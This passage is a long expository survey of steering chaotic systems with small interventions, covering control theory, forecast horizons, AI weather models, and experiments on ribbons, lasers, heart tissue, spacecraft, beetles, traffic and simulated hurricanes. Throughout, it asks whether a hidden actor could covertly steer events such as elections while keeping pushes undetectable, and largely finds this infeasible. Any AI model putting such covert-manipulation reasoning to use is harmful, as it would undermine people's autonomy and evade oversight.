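*Event-triggered stabilization of disturbed linear systems over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues, 2018) included random disturbances and found that long delays required even higher rates than the theorem gives. *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti, 2019) tested the approach on an upside-down pendulum in a laboratory, and the required rate again rose with the delay. Event-triggered control might suit a hidden actor because it leaves fewer messages for others to intercept, but the sensor still has to keep watching to know when to transmit.

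### Where the theory stops

The method of Ott and colleagues stabilizes orbits that already exist and doesn't create very different ones. If r can vary only between 3.85 and 3.95, the fixed point of the logistic map can lie anywhere from 0.740 to 0.747. The system often passes close to 0.5, but to hold it there the controller would have to reduce r to 2, far outside that range. Small pushes can only select among motions close to those the system could have followed by itself, but the choice can still be very wide. Boccaletti and colleagues describe how small current pulses can make a chaotic electrical oscillator produce positive and negative voltage peaks in an order that spells out a message.

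Open-loop control, which never measures the system's state, offers much less. Touchette and Lloyd show that if the logistic map is chaotic at every permitted setting, an open-loop controller cannot reduce the uncertainty about x through its choice of setting. It can at best choose the setting at which the uncertainty grows most slowly. Some open-loop interventions do stabilize an unstable system, as the vibrating pivot does for a pendulum, but they work by changing the system so that small deviations from the desired state shrink instead of growing.

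Systems with many unstable directions are harder to steer. The required data rate is a sum over those directions, and *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, over noisy communication links, each one adds its own requirement for reliable information. The pushes must also be able to influence every unstable direction. Even when there is only one, small pushes cannot stabilize some fixed points because changing the parameter hardly affects the growing deviation.

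Waiting for the system to approach the target on its own also becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Macau and Grebogi give the average time to reach a neighbourhood of size ε as proportional to ε^(−D), where D is the dimension of the chaotic set near the target. Ignoring a constant factor, when ε is 0.01 this is 100 steps if D is 1 and 10²⁰ steps if D is 10. Targeting shortens the wait, but the controller then has to calculate routes through a space with many more dimensions.

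Boccaletti and colleagues used a model of the kicked rods to demonstrate control of a system with two unstable directions. The uncontrolled system has 32 unstable fixed points, and a controller that adjusts only the strength of the kicks can move it from one to another. To keep the wait short, they allowed changes of up to about 10 percent of the normal strength, so the changes were not especially small. In 2000 they still considered how to control patterns in systems that extend through space, such as turbulent fluids, an open question.

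The method also assumes that the rules stay much the same while the controller records the system, learns its orbits and waits for it to return. This is reasonable for a laboratory circuit, but in a society people learn and institutions change, so a situation that resembles an earlier one may develop differently.

### Controllers that learn from data

More recent methods can deal with some of these difficulties. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) used noisy readings of only part of the system to control simulations of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos that varies in both space and time.

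Ozan and colleagues' controller has three parts. The first is an approximate model that forecasts how the whole system will develop. They tried two kinds, a simplified physical model and a neural network trained on data. The second is a statistical procedure called an ensemble Kalman filter. Whenever new readings arrive, it compares them with a set of forecasts and corrects the estimated state, giving more weight to the readings or the forecasts, whichever are less uncertain. The third is a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward and uses the corrected estimate to choose the pushes. They report that the method estimated the system's state and suppressed the chaos in real time.

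This is an advance over methods that need a complete measurement of the state, and it shows that a controller can work with an approximate model if new measurements keep correcting it. But the controller still needs frequent measurements, and its task was to calm the system. Causing a particular event at a chosen time and keeping the pushes too small for an observer to notice would be different tasks.

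It is also unclear how well such methods would work on systems that nobody can simulate accurately. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, write that using the standard equations of control fully requires an accurate map of which parts affect which, a description of how they interact and precise parameter values. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. At the time, for example, maps of the interactions between proteins in human cells covered less than 20 percent of the possible interactions. Liu and Barabási add that researchers can answer many basic questions about control without all these details, and learning from data can supply some of what is missing. Reinforcement learning, however, needs many attempts. Ozan and colleagues could let their program practise on a simulated system, but someone trying to steer an election would have to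 practise on a model of voters or on the voters themselves.

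## Why amplification does not improve aim

In the targeting example, a small change to r brought the logistic map to its fixed point in three steps because the controller knew the starting value exactly. A real controller never has exact knowledge of the starting state, and chaos amplifies the error in its estimate along with the effect of the intervention.

### The ratio of push to uncertainty

Suppose a steerer estimates the state with a typical error e and then applies a push of size d, and that both lie along the direction in which small differences grow. While they stay small, the system multiplies both by the same growth factor G. Therefore

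shift in the outcome / spread of possible outcomes = Gd / Ge = d/e

Chaos enlarges the effect of the push, but it enlarges the range of outcomes possible without the push by the same factor, so the ratio between the two does not change.

Suppose a storm is heading for a city and errors in its track double ten times before it arrives, so G is 1,024. The steerer wants it to pass north of the city, knows its position to within 100 metres (one standard deviation of a normal distribution), and can push it 10 metres north, so d = e/10. By the time the storm arrives, the push has moved its track by about 10 km, but the uncertainty has grown to about 100 km. If the storm was equally likely to pass on either side, the push raises the chance that it passes to the north from 50 to 54 percent. The push changes the side in only about 4 cases out of 100, those in which the storm would have passed less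 than 10 km to the south, and the steerer can't tell in advance which cases these are.

Now suppose the steerer knows the position to within 1 metre, so d = 10e. The same push moves the track by 10 km, but the uncertainty on arrival is only 1 km. If the steerer expects a storm to pass 8 km south of the city, it can make the storm pass north of the city instead with a probability of about 98 percent.

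Between these cases, a push equal to e raises a 50 percent chance to 84 percent, and a push of twice e raises it to 98 percent. Reliable steering with a single push therefore requires a push noticeably larger than the steerer's uncertainty. An observer who measured the storm as precisely as the steerer did, just before and just after the push, would have some chance of noticing the push, so to steer reliably and stay hidden, the steerer has to know the storm's state better than any observer does.

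Waiting for more amplification doesn't help. After twelve doublings, the 10-metre push has moved the track by 40 km, but the spread is 400 km and the chance is still 54 percent. Delaying the push without measuring again is worse, because after five doublings the uncertainty has grown from 100 metres to 3.2 km, and a 10-metre push is 1/320 of that.

The ratio d/e also stops being a guide once differences are no longer small. In the logistic map, a slightly higher x gives a higher next value if x is below 0.5 and a lower one if x is above 0.5. When the steerer's uncertainty covers both sides of 0.5, the steerer can no longer tell whether its push will raise or lower the next value. Some steps later, the possible states fill the system's whole range, and the odds of each outcome are the same with or without the push.

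### What measuring again can do

A steerer cannot reduce e to almost nothing by watching the system for a long time before acting. Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable States I*, show that if the observations contain any noise, a set of states remains that nobody could tell apart from the true one, even with a perfect model and an infinite record of past observations.

A system with one growing direction shows why. Suppose each reading has an independent error s, and deviations grow by a factor a between readings. A reading from n steps ago locates the present state only to within s × aⁿ, so old readings soon become almost worthless. The best possible combination of all past readings leaves an uncertainty of

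e = s √(1 − 1/a²)

With one reading per doubling, e is 0.87 s, hardly better than the latest reading alone. With a hundred readings per doubling, it falls to 0.12 s. Measuring more often therefore helps much more than measuring for longer.

Repeated measurement helps more if the steerer can also push again. Suppose the steerer locates the storm to within 100 metres once per doubling and pushes it back toward the intended track each time. The final uncertainty is then about 170 metres instead of 100 km, and it is the same after ten doublings or a hundred.

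But the typical correction is about 150 metres, 15 times the original push. To keep the typical correction to 10 metres, the steerer would have to measure the position to within about 7 metres. Feedback lets the steerer keep control beyond the forecast horizon, but the pushes must still be large enough to cancel the errors that build up between measurements. Miyoshi and Sun could use pushes far smaller than the error of a single observation partly because they combined many observations, pushed repeatedly and aimed only to keep the system somewhere within one wing.

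### A horizon that better measurement cannot move

In the storm example, a better instrument always extends the forecast, but only slightly. No reduction in the initial error can extend the stricter limit that Palmer describes, which Lorenz first proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969).

Lorenz divided the flow into scales, each half the size of the one before, and calculated how errors at one scale produce errors at the others. An error in the smallest eddies soon grows as large as it can, then disturbs eddies twice the size, and so on upward. How long each stage takes depends on how the flow's energy is distributed. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give a short version of the argument. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies, and E(k) the kinetic energy at that wavenumber. The only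 combination of the two that has the units of time is

t ∝ 1 / √(k³ E(k))

If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), halving the size of the eddies multiplies t by 2^(−(3−p)/2). Lorenz took p = 5/3 for the atmosphere, which makes this factor 0.63. The stages from infinitely small eddies to the largest then add up to 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, or 2.7 times the duration of the last stage. With p = 7/3 the total is 4.8 times the last stage. With p = 3 every stage takes equally long, so the total has no limit, and a small enough error would allow a forecast of any length. For the atmosphere, Lorenz's model gave forecast limits of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

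A mathematical proof seems to contradict the idea of a fixed horizon. For two-dimensional flow, the kind Lorenz modelled, the error at any chosen time is at most some finite number L times the initial error, so a small enough initial error always makes a forecast for that time possible. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results. When p is below 3, L keeps growing as a model includes finer motions, until the model reaches the scale at which viscosity smooths out the flow, around a millimetre in air. No practical model or observing network comes close to resolving motions that small, so in practice the horizon is fixed.

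In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue that Lorenz's butterfly metaphor referred to this finite barrier rather than to the milder sensitivity of his 1963 equations. The barrier remains unproved for three-dimensional flow, but they find evidence for it in the atmosphere for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the viscous scale. They describe it as intermittent, and say that ensemble forecasts (sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states) can show in advance when it will occur. Such forecasts are of limited use to a steerer, because a small-scale push spreads only on days when the errors around it spread too, and otherwise fades.

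An actual butterfly may be too small to matter. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that at the scale of a wing, friction between molecules would damp the disturbance before it could cause a tornado. Others expect very small disturbances in turbulence to survive. In UC San Diego's *You Didn't See It Coming*, the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld describes a mechanism "faster than chaos" that amplifies them within a finite time. But even a push that survives has to compete with every other disturbance of its size, which is a problem for anyone trying to steer the system.

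The different growth rates also change the ratio d/e. Palmer notes that today's observations determine the large-scale weather pattern well, but that errors at the scale of a kilometre are already almost as large as they can be. A push the size of a small cloud therefore starts with a very low ratio. A broad, gentle push starts with a higher ratio, but errors in the clouds grow faster than the push does, so the ratio falls as those errors spread to larger scales.

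### What AI weather models show about the horizon

Physics-based simulations support the idea of a fixed forecast horizon. Selz and Craig ran sets of five forecasts from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's state uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, a German weather model, the variance in the winds between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. They then varied the size of the starting differences, using only coarser versions of ICON because the most detailed one would have needed too much computation. The useful forecast lengthened steadily as they cut the uncertainty to a tenth of today's level, but further cuts added less and less, and the forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

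None of the six AI models tested reproduced this behaviour consistently. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, differences grew at the same slow rate however small they were at the start, as if better measurement could extend forecasts without limit. GraphCast showed a limit of about 15 days, but it came from numerical noise spread evenly over the globe instead of from differences growing in rainy areas. Running GraphCast on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip reduced the noise and moved the limit to about 17 days. In two other models, the same switch removed the noise.

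In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran 50 forecasts with each of four AI ensemble models, starting from the June 2021 date that Selz and Craig had used. In all four models, differences between the forecasts spread from smaller to larger scales over five days, as they should. At a scale of about 400 km, the differences in three of the models started near their maximum, so they had little room to grow quickly. The fourth model, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of the variance in a physics-based ensemble and didn't catch up.

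Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing growth differently. With their adjusted starting states, GraphCast stayed close to the real weather of 2020, a year outside its training data, and its forecasts met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the atmosphere really is that predictable at large scales. If so, errors in the clouds would only weakly affect the broad pattern, and leaving them out of an AI model would do little harm.

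Their method is itself a way of steering the model. They found each change to the starting state by working backward from the errors in the forecast. The changes were about as large as the typical error in an estimate of the atmosphere's state. Small differences in GraphCast double in about a day, so these changes strongly affect the forecast over the following weeks. The long agreement may therefore partly show how well someone can steer GraphCast when they know its exact rules and the desired path in advance.

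Vonich and Hakim give reasons to think it shows more than this. They adjusted only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as they were trying to match. On average, their changes also strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests is too weak in the original data. But the improvement carried over only partly to Pangu-Weather. That check also used starting states fitted to 14 days of weather, so it offers little independent support for a one-month horizon.

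Their work also shows how precise the steering would need to be. To fit more than 14 days, they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic because the necessary adjustments became too fine for numbers with about seven significant digits, which are already far more precise than any weather instrument's measurements.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest how a model can forecast well without reproducing the fast growth of small errors. They used a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. An AI model that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the correct value. A model that learned from every variable at every step reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The first model had learned the average effect of the fast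 variables without taking on their errors.

Researchers found another sign that AI weather models learn a smoother system than the real one when they trained a model to run backward. It reconstructed past weather with some skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecast model. Running the physical equations backward fails almost at once, because friction in reverse makes small errors grow very quickly.

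The forecasting skill of AI models is real, since researchers measure it against actual weather, but the slow growth of tiny differences inside these models is much weaker evidence about the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that physics-based models also have faults, so disagreeing with one doesn't prove an AI model wrong. Still, the physics-based model ICON produces fast growth where theory predicts it, and no AI model that Selz and Craig tested does. A predictability limit of about two weeks therefore remains better supported than one of a month, at least for a forecaster who doesn't know the later weather.

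These faults matter more for steering than for forecasting. Selz and Craig find that AI models respond fairly realistically to differences as large as today's uncertainty. Most models would predict too weak a response to the much smaller pushes that would be easiest to hide, and all would put the response in the wrong places.

### When the equations are slightly wrong

So far the steerer's equations for the storm have been exact. Suppose instead that they misplace it by 100 metres during each doubling, always in the same direction. The first error doubles nine more times before the storm arrives, the second doubles eight times, and so on, for a total of

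100 m × (512 + 256 + … + 1) ≈ 102 km

This ruins the favourable case, in which the steerer knew the position to within 1 metre. The steerer still expects the push to make the storm pass 10 km further north, give or take 1 km, but the whole forecast is off by 102 km, and the calculated spread does not reflect this error.

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues make a general argument of this kind about structural model error, where a model's equations differ in form from the rules of the real system. Someone with a perfect model can handle an uncertain starting state by giving probabilities instead of a single prediction. The paper argues that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model makes such probabilities unreliable. Supporters of the argument call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

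The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors reply that no such effect threatens the kind of forecasts meteorologists make. Part of the dispute concerns structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its overall pattern of behaviour intact. Few realistic models meet this condition, but that only means some small change would alter the pattern. Most small changes might not, or might take a long time to have a noticeable effect. In a chaotic system, by contrast, almost any small error in the starting state grows, and at a known rate. Winsberg and his co-authors also reject the other main support for the hawkmoth effect, an example in which two slightly different versions of the logistic map come to give very different probabilities, because one example can't show that typical model errors do the same.

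Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answer that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how useful its probability forecasts can be for making decisions. This claim allows for forecasts that work well for days and fail later. Weather forecasting seems to be evidence against the strongest reading of the 2014 argument. Every weather model is wrong in some respects, yet Palmer describes relief agencies that send supplies ahead of a storm when the forecast probability passes a set threshold.

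Those agencies can rely on the probabilities because forecasters have a long record to check them against. If events given a 70 percent chance happen only 60 percent of the time, forecasters can correct for the difference. A steerer that acts repeatedly in similar conditions can do the same. In the storm example, it could notice the 100-metre error after the first doubling and correct for it from then on.

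An imperfect model may also predict the effect of a push better than it predicts the outcome. If the steerer runs the model with and without the push, many of the errors appear in both runs and cancel in the difference between them. The steerer can then be right that the push moves the storm 10 km north while being wrong by 102 km about where the storm will go. Over many storms, such pushes would still send a few more north. This advantage lasts only until the forecast track is so far off that the real storm meets different winds from the simulated one. A push that moves the simulated storm north might then move the real one south.

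Steering is hardest when the steerer gets only a single push at an event that won't recur, such as a particular election. The steerer has no record of similar pushes to help correct its model, and the outcome may be settled before it sees how wrong the forecast was.

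## Laboratory and engineering systems that have been steered

A laboratory oscillator, unlike an election, goes through much the same motions thousands of times, so an experimenter can learn how it responds to pushes before trying to steer it. William Ditto and two co-workers did this at the end of 1990, in the first experiment to use the method of Ott and colleagues.

### Ribbons, circuits and lasers

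The experimenters used a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin strip whose stiffness changes a great deal in a weak magnetic field. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, the strip was 10 cm long and stood upright, with its lowest 3.5 cm clamped. A magnetic field that rose and fell 0.85 times a second made it sway chaotically, and a light sensor recorded its position once per cycle. The experimenters took 2,350 readings over about 46 minutes and used them to map how each position led to the next. They also measured how the fixed point, the position that leads back to itself, moved when they slightly changed the steady part of the field. A computer then made the corrections by adjusting that part of the field.

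The ribbon repeated the same sway more than 200,000 times, for about 64 hours, with pushes of at most 9 percent of the undisturbed value. The experimenters could also hold it in a motion that repeated every second cycle. The computer calculated each correction in about a thousandth of a cycle, so delay hardly mattered. The control worked despite noise and errors in the measured map.

The size of the push needed depends on the motion the experimenter wants. When the physicist E. R. Hunt controlled a chaotic diode circuit, changes of about 0.5 percent were enough for motions that repeat quickly, but longer patterns needed about 10 percent. The longest, which repeated only after more than 20 oscillations, needed even larger changes, which visibly distorted the motion they were meant to preserve.

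A much smaller push, applied without feedback, worked in an experiment on a magnetic crystal. Azevedo and Rezende added an oscillation about a ten-thousandth as strong as the constant magnetic field, and tried different frequencies until the chaotic waves in the crystal became regular. Like the vibrating pivot of the upside-down pendulum, the oscillation changed the system's own behaviour, so they did not have to measure its state. But they could choose only among the regular motions they found this way.

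In 1992, Rajarshi Roy and co-workers controlled a much faster system, a laser whose infrared light passes through a crystal that turns some of it green. The crystal makes many patterns of light in the laser interact, and the brightness fluctuates chaotically. The brightness can change faster than a computer could calculate a correction, so the team used a simpler rule. At regular intervals, a circuit compared the brightness with a reference level and briefly changed the current powering the laser in proportion to the difference. When the chaos was weak, current changes of a few percent made the brightness follow several repeating patterns, the longest with nine pulses.

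This stopped working when the laser produced much green light and the chaos became strong. The experimenters could still steady the output by setting the reference level to the average brightness, and the corrections then became very small. However, they lost control whenever they changed the laser's power and had to readjust the settings. Later work tracked the desired state as the power changed and kept the infrared output stable up to three times the power at which the laser switches on. The laser has many more interacting parts than the ribbon, so this is some evidence that a controller doesn't need a detailed model of every part.

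Experimenters have also controlled a physical counterpart of Lorenz's 1963 equations. Singer and Bau filled an upright ring-shaped tube with fluid, heated its lower half and cooled its upper half. The fluid circulated around the ring, reversing direction at irregular times. They measured the temperature difference between the two sides of the ring and adjusted the heater in proportion to it, which stopped the chaotic oscillations. Another group adjusted the inflow of two ingredients in a chemical reaction to hold the reaction in one rhythm for about 28 minutes and then in a second for about 35.

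### Rabbit hearts and the doubts that followed

The heart experiment attracted more attention because it suggested a medical use. In *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (1992), Garfinkel, Spano and colleagues kept pieces of rabbit heart muscle alive with a flow of oxygenated fluid. The drug ouabain, often with adrenaline, made the muscle beat by itself, at first regularly and then, in about 85 percent of the preparations, very irregularly. The irregular phase lasted up to several minutes before the muscle permanently stopped beating, so the controller had to learn quickly.

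A computer measured the time between beats and plotted each interval against the one before. On this plot, a perfectly regular heartbeat is a fixed point. The computer spent 5 to 60 seconds finding the fixed point and the directions in which the intervals moved toward and away from it. When the intervals next came close to the fixed point, the computer predicted the time of the next natural beat and used an electric pulse to trigger that beat slightly early, timed to bring the intervals onto the path that leads toward the fixed point. The method of Ott and colleagues changes a setting of the whole system, but the experimenters found none they could change quickly enough.

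Control worked in 8 of 11 runs. The computer triggered at most one beat in three on average, and the irregular rhythm returned when the pulses stopped. Pulses at a fixed rate never restored a regular rhythm, even when they came about as often as the controlled ones. In one run, the experimenters changed a constant in the formula that set the timing, and control failed. These comparisons are good evidence that the timing of the pulses mattered.

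The pulses were small only in duration. Each lasted three thousandths of a second, but its voltage was twice what was needed to trigger a beat, and it set off a full contraction of the muscle. The experimenters could only shorten the interval between beats, because an early pulse brings a beat forward and nothing reliably delays one. The result was a pattern that repeated every two or three beats, never a steady heartbeat. The pulses usually missed the intended path slightly, so the rhythm drifted away from it and the computer had to bring it back.

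Garfinkel and colleagues wrote that the relevance to human patients was not established, because only a lethal dose of such a drug would be likely to cause such a severe disturbance. They inferred chaos from the shape of the plotted intervals. Successful control doesn't confirm that inference, because the same corrections could stabilize an unstable rhythm that ordinary noise keeps disturbing.

A whole heart in fibrillation is harder to control because it does not have a single rhythm. Many waves of electrical activity travel through the muscle at once and break up, so different parts behave differently. Researchers later applied the rabbit method to fibrillation in the upper chambers of the human heart. According to *Controlling spatiotemporal chaos and spiral turbulence in excitable media* (2007), a review of the field, others have questioned whether control at one place can suppress this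 kind of chaos, and further attempts with pulses at a single site failed to end fibrillation.

Emergency defibrillators therefore still rely on strong shocks. *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart*, from the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, gives typical figures of 1,000 volts and 30 amperes for 12 milliseconds, or about 360 joules. Researchers there are working on a gentler method that uses natural irregularities in the tissue as many simultaneous control sites. Even if it succeeds, it will do so by reaching many parts of the heart together rather than through one well-chosen push.

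### Spacecraft near the Moon

NASA made the first visit to a comet by steering a probe with small pushes. In 1982, it began planning to meet the comet Giacobini–Zinner, due in mid-1985. A new launch would have been expensive, but ISEE-3, a probe already used for another mission, was still in space with a little fuel. Robert Farquhar and co-workers designed a complicated route around the Earth and Moon that ended with a very close pass over the Moon's surface, which sent the probe toward the comet. In a 2006 encyclopedia article, Ott treats the encounter as an early example of targeting and writes that it depended on the chaos in the probe's unpowered motion.

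A calculation shows how a pass near the Moon magnifies a push. The Moon's gravity turns the path of a passing probe by an angle δ, where

tan(δ/2) = GM / (b v²)

GM is 4,903 km³/s² for the Moon, v is the probe's speed relative to the Moon before gravity accelerates it, and b is the distance by which it would miss the Moon's centre if there were no gravity. If v is 1 km/s and b is 4,625 km, the probe passes about 100 km above the surface and turns through 93 degrees.

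Now suppose the probe fires its engine 30 days before it reaches the Moon and changes its sideways speed by 1 cm/s. By arrival, b has changed by 26 km, which changes the angle by about a third of a degree. The velocity after the pass then differs by 5.6 m/s, or 560 times the original push. If we ignore other gravity, the probe is 48,000 km from its original course after another 100 days. Without the Moon, the same push would have moved it only 112 km.

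The Moon magnifies errors as much as it magnifies the push, so the result again depends on the ratio of the push to the uncertainty. If ground stations measure the probe's velocity to within 1 mm/s, the push is ten times the uncertainty both before and after the pass. Few systems allow a ratio like this. The laws of gravity are known very precisely, only a few bodies matter, almost nothing else disturbs a probe in empty space, and the Moon's orbit doesn't depend on what people plan. Errors also grow slowly enough for engineers to track the probe by radio, recalculate its route and correct it long before the next sensitive moment.

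Japan's Hiten probe used similar sensitivity to reach the Moon in 1991, when it had too little fuel for a conventional arrival. It first travelled more than a million kilometres from the Earth, where the Sun's gravity could provide much of the change in orbit it needed. Such routes save fuel but take longer, and they exist only where gravity allows them.

### Beetles in bottles

Populations of insects are closer to the systems that a social steerer would face, since births and deaths are partly random. Desharnais, Costantino and colleagues (2001), in *Chaos and population control of insect outbreaks*, used a mathematical model to find out when adding a few flour beetles would calm a chaotic population. The model predicts the numbers of larvae L, pupae P and adults A two weeks later:

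L′ = bA exp(−c₁A − c₂L)

P′ = (1 − m)L

A′ = P exp(−0.35A) + 0.04A

Here b is the number of larvae each adult would produce if nothing ate the eggs, and m is the death rate of larvae. Adults and larvae eat eggs, at rates set by c₁ and c₂, and adults also eat pupae. In two weeks, a small difference between two model populations can shrink to about a third of its size or grow about 50-fold, depending on when it occurs. The populations are most sensitive when they have many pupae but few larvae and adults.

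*Nonlinear stochastic population dynamics* (Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues, 2005) describes the experiment in detail. The team kept nine populations in small bottles of flour and counted them every two weeks. After 132 weeks, they began adding three adults to three of the populations whenever a count found no more than 150 larvae and no more than three adults. They added three adults to another three populations whenever a count exceeded either limit, and left the last three alone.

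The swings in larval numbers became much smaller in the populations that received beetles at the sensitive moments. The swings stayed large in the populations that received beetles at other times, even though those populations received more beetles in total. After 78 weeks the team stopped adding beetles, and over the next 54 weeks the large swings returned, as the model had predicted. The comparison is convincing because it separates the effect of timing from the effect of extra beetles. It also shows that a model with only three variables can find the right moments despite random births and deaths.

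But adding three beetles is a small intervention only compared with the hundreds of larvae at a peak. The rule applied when a bottle held three adults or fewer, so each addition at least doubled the number of adults, and anyone who counted them before and after would have noticed. In the model, three extra adults also reduce the number of pupae that survive to adulthood by 65 percent, since e^(−0.35 × 3) is about 0.35.

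The team also controlled the adult death rate and the number of new adults throughout the experiment to keep the populations chaotic. A wild population would not follow the equations so closely. Costantino and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried the approach on an abundant species in the field, and wrote that doing so would need a model that could predict wild populations accurately.

### One car in a traffic jam

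Traffic experiments involve people who don't know how the controller will act. When cars follow each other closely, a driver who brakes a little makes the next driver brake slightly harder, and the disturbance can grow into a stop-and-go wave with no visible cause. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested whether one partly automated car could remove such waves from a ring of 22 cars.

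After about 90 seconds of ordinary driving, a steady wave had formed, with every car repeatedly speeding up and braking. A computer then took control of one car's speed while a person kept steering, and the wave soon disappeared. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the cars also used less fuel and braked hard less often. A controlled car can remove the wave by keeping close to the average speed. It lets a gap open when the car ahead accelerates and closes it when that car brakes, so it doesn't pass the braking on to the drivers behind.

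This is an instability but not necessarily chaos, since nearly identical starting conditions on the ring lead to much the same wave. The controller therefore only has to damp one disturbance, wherever it began, and can do this by reacting to the car in front, without predicting which of many possible futures will occur.

Drivers on a ring also cannot leave the controlled car's influence, whereas drivers on a motorway can overtake it or move into the gap it leaves. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, with 100 controlled vehicles in ordinary traffic. Researchers cannot repeat the same morning without those vehicles, so any estimate of their benefit depends on a counterfactual baseline. The ring-road result shows that one car in 22 can be enough when nobody can overtake, but it would be a mistake to apply that proportion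 to open roads.

### How the cases compare

| System | Unstable directions | Quality of the model | Feedback | Size of the push | Could an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | One | Good near the fixed point | Every 1.2 seconds, with almost no delay | Up to 9% | Yes, the swaying became regular |
| Laser | Unclear, as many patterns of light interact | No detailed model needed | About as fast as the fluctuations | A few percent | Yes, the brightness became steady or repetitive |
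| Rabbit heart tissue | One in the plot of beat intervals | Rough, learned in under a minute or so | Every beat | At most one beat in three triggered early, on average | Yes, from the pulses and the rhythm |
| Comet probe | Few | Excellent | Radio tracking between engine firings | Small, because little fuel remained | Yes, by tracking the probe |
| Flour beetles | At most three | Good in the laboratory | Every two weeks | Three adults, at least doubling their number | Yes, by counting |
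| Ring road | One main wave | Little prediction needed | Continuous | One car in 22 | Yes from above, but perhaps not from another car |

Engineers could track the comet probe many times before an error grew much, whereas a difference between beetle populations could grow about 50-fold from one count to the next. The beetle team managed with so few measurements because it only had to recognize the sensitive moments, not hold the population to an exact path. Steering a society unnoticed would probably involve many unstable directions, a poor model and a very small push, and none of these cases combines all three. The experimenters also had nobody working against them and no reason to hide. Most wanted regular behaviour, which is easy to notice in a normally irregular system, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well a controller could do if it also had to keep the result looking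 natural.

### Sending a system to a chosen state

Making a system calm or regular is a much narrower achievement than making it do whatever the controller wants. The experimenters held the ribbon and the laser close to motions these systems already contained. The heart tissue's repeating pattern came partly from the controller's imperfect corrections, aimed at a steady beat. The beetle and traffic experiments aimed only to reduce the swings. The clearest exception among the laboratory experiments is the targeting experiment of 1992. Shinbrot and colleagues report that they could start from any state and quickly reach any "accessible" one, which excludes states that small pushes can't reach.

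In a related paper, Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) give a simple way to choose the pushes and show that it works even with some noise. The method applies to systems that can be described by a map with roughly one variable, such as the logistic map. These are much simpler than systems in which thousands of variables matter. Still, the comet probe shows that targeting can work outside the laboratory when the system's rules are known well enough.

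Experiments on communication come closer to free choice, because the sender has to produce whatever sequence the message requires. Besides the electrical oscillator whose voltage peaks can spell out a message, Boccaletti and colleagues list experiments in which Roy's group sent and decoded messages with chaotic lasers. The controlled signal stays irregular, so there is no steady rhythm to reveal the control. Another group made irregularity the goal, using timed pulses to keep nerve cell activity in slices of rat brain from becoming regular, since epileptic seizures involve cells firing in step.

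An intervention can still be detectable when the system it steers looks irregular. One proposal for secret communication was to add a weak message to a much stronger chaotic signal, which a receiver with a matching chaotic system could then remove. Pérez and Cerdeira showed that an eavesdropper could extract the message if the chaos involved only a few variables, and researchers turned to more complicated systems in the hope of better security. The systems that experimenters have steered most precisely are also simple, so an observer with a good recording could learn their rules much as the controller does, and then look for departures from them.

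## Simulated attempts to steer the weather, and field trials

The atmosphere has far more variables than a laser or a bottle of beetles, and nobody can rerun a day's weather. Researchers who want to steer the weather therefore work mostly with simulations, where they can compare the same storm with and without an intervention. Ross Hoffman, a meteorologist at a US research company, described a general scheme in *Controlling the global weather* (2002). He and his co-workers then tried it on simulations of the destructive 1992 hurricanes Andrew and Iniki.

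### Hurricanes in a perfectly known atmosphere

Hoffman's group adapted 4D-Var, a technique that weather centres use to set the starting state of a forecast. 4D-Var looks for the smallest change to a first guess that makes the simulated weather match the observations. The group replaced the observations with a goal, as Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn explain in *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather* (2011). In simplified form, the computer minimizes

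size of the initial change + w × damage

where w sets how much weight the damage carries. A larger w gives less damage but requires larger changes.

For Hurricane Andrew, Hoffman and colleagues counted no damage where the wind was below 25 metres per second and total loss where it was above 90, and weighted the result by property value. They let the computer change only the initial temperatures, and had it minimise damage between four and six hours later. The changes it found formed rings around the storm, with large regions more than 0.6 °C warmer or cooler. These rings seem to have travelled inward as waves, met at the centre and briefly taken energy out of the wind. Six hours after the start, the simulation had no damaging winds over land, but they returned soon afterwards. The group therefore thought a real attempt might need a continuous series of changes.

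For Iniki, the goal was to have the storm in a different position six hours later. The simulated storm reached that position, continued parallel to its original track and missed the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Changing only the temperatures worked less well.

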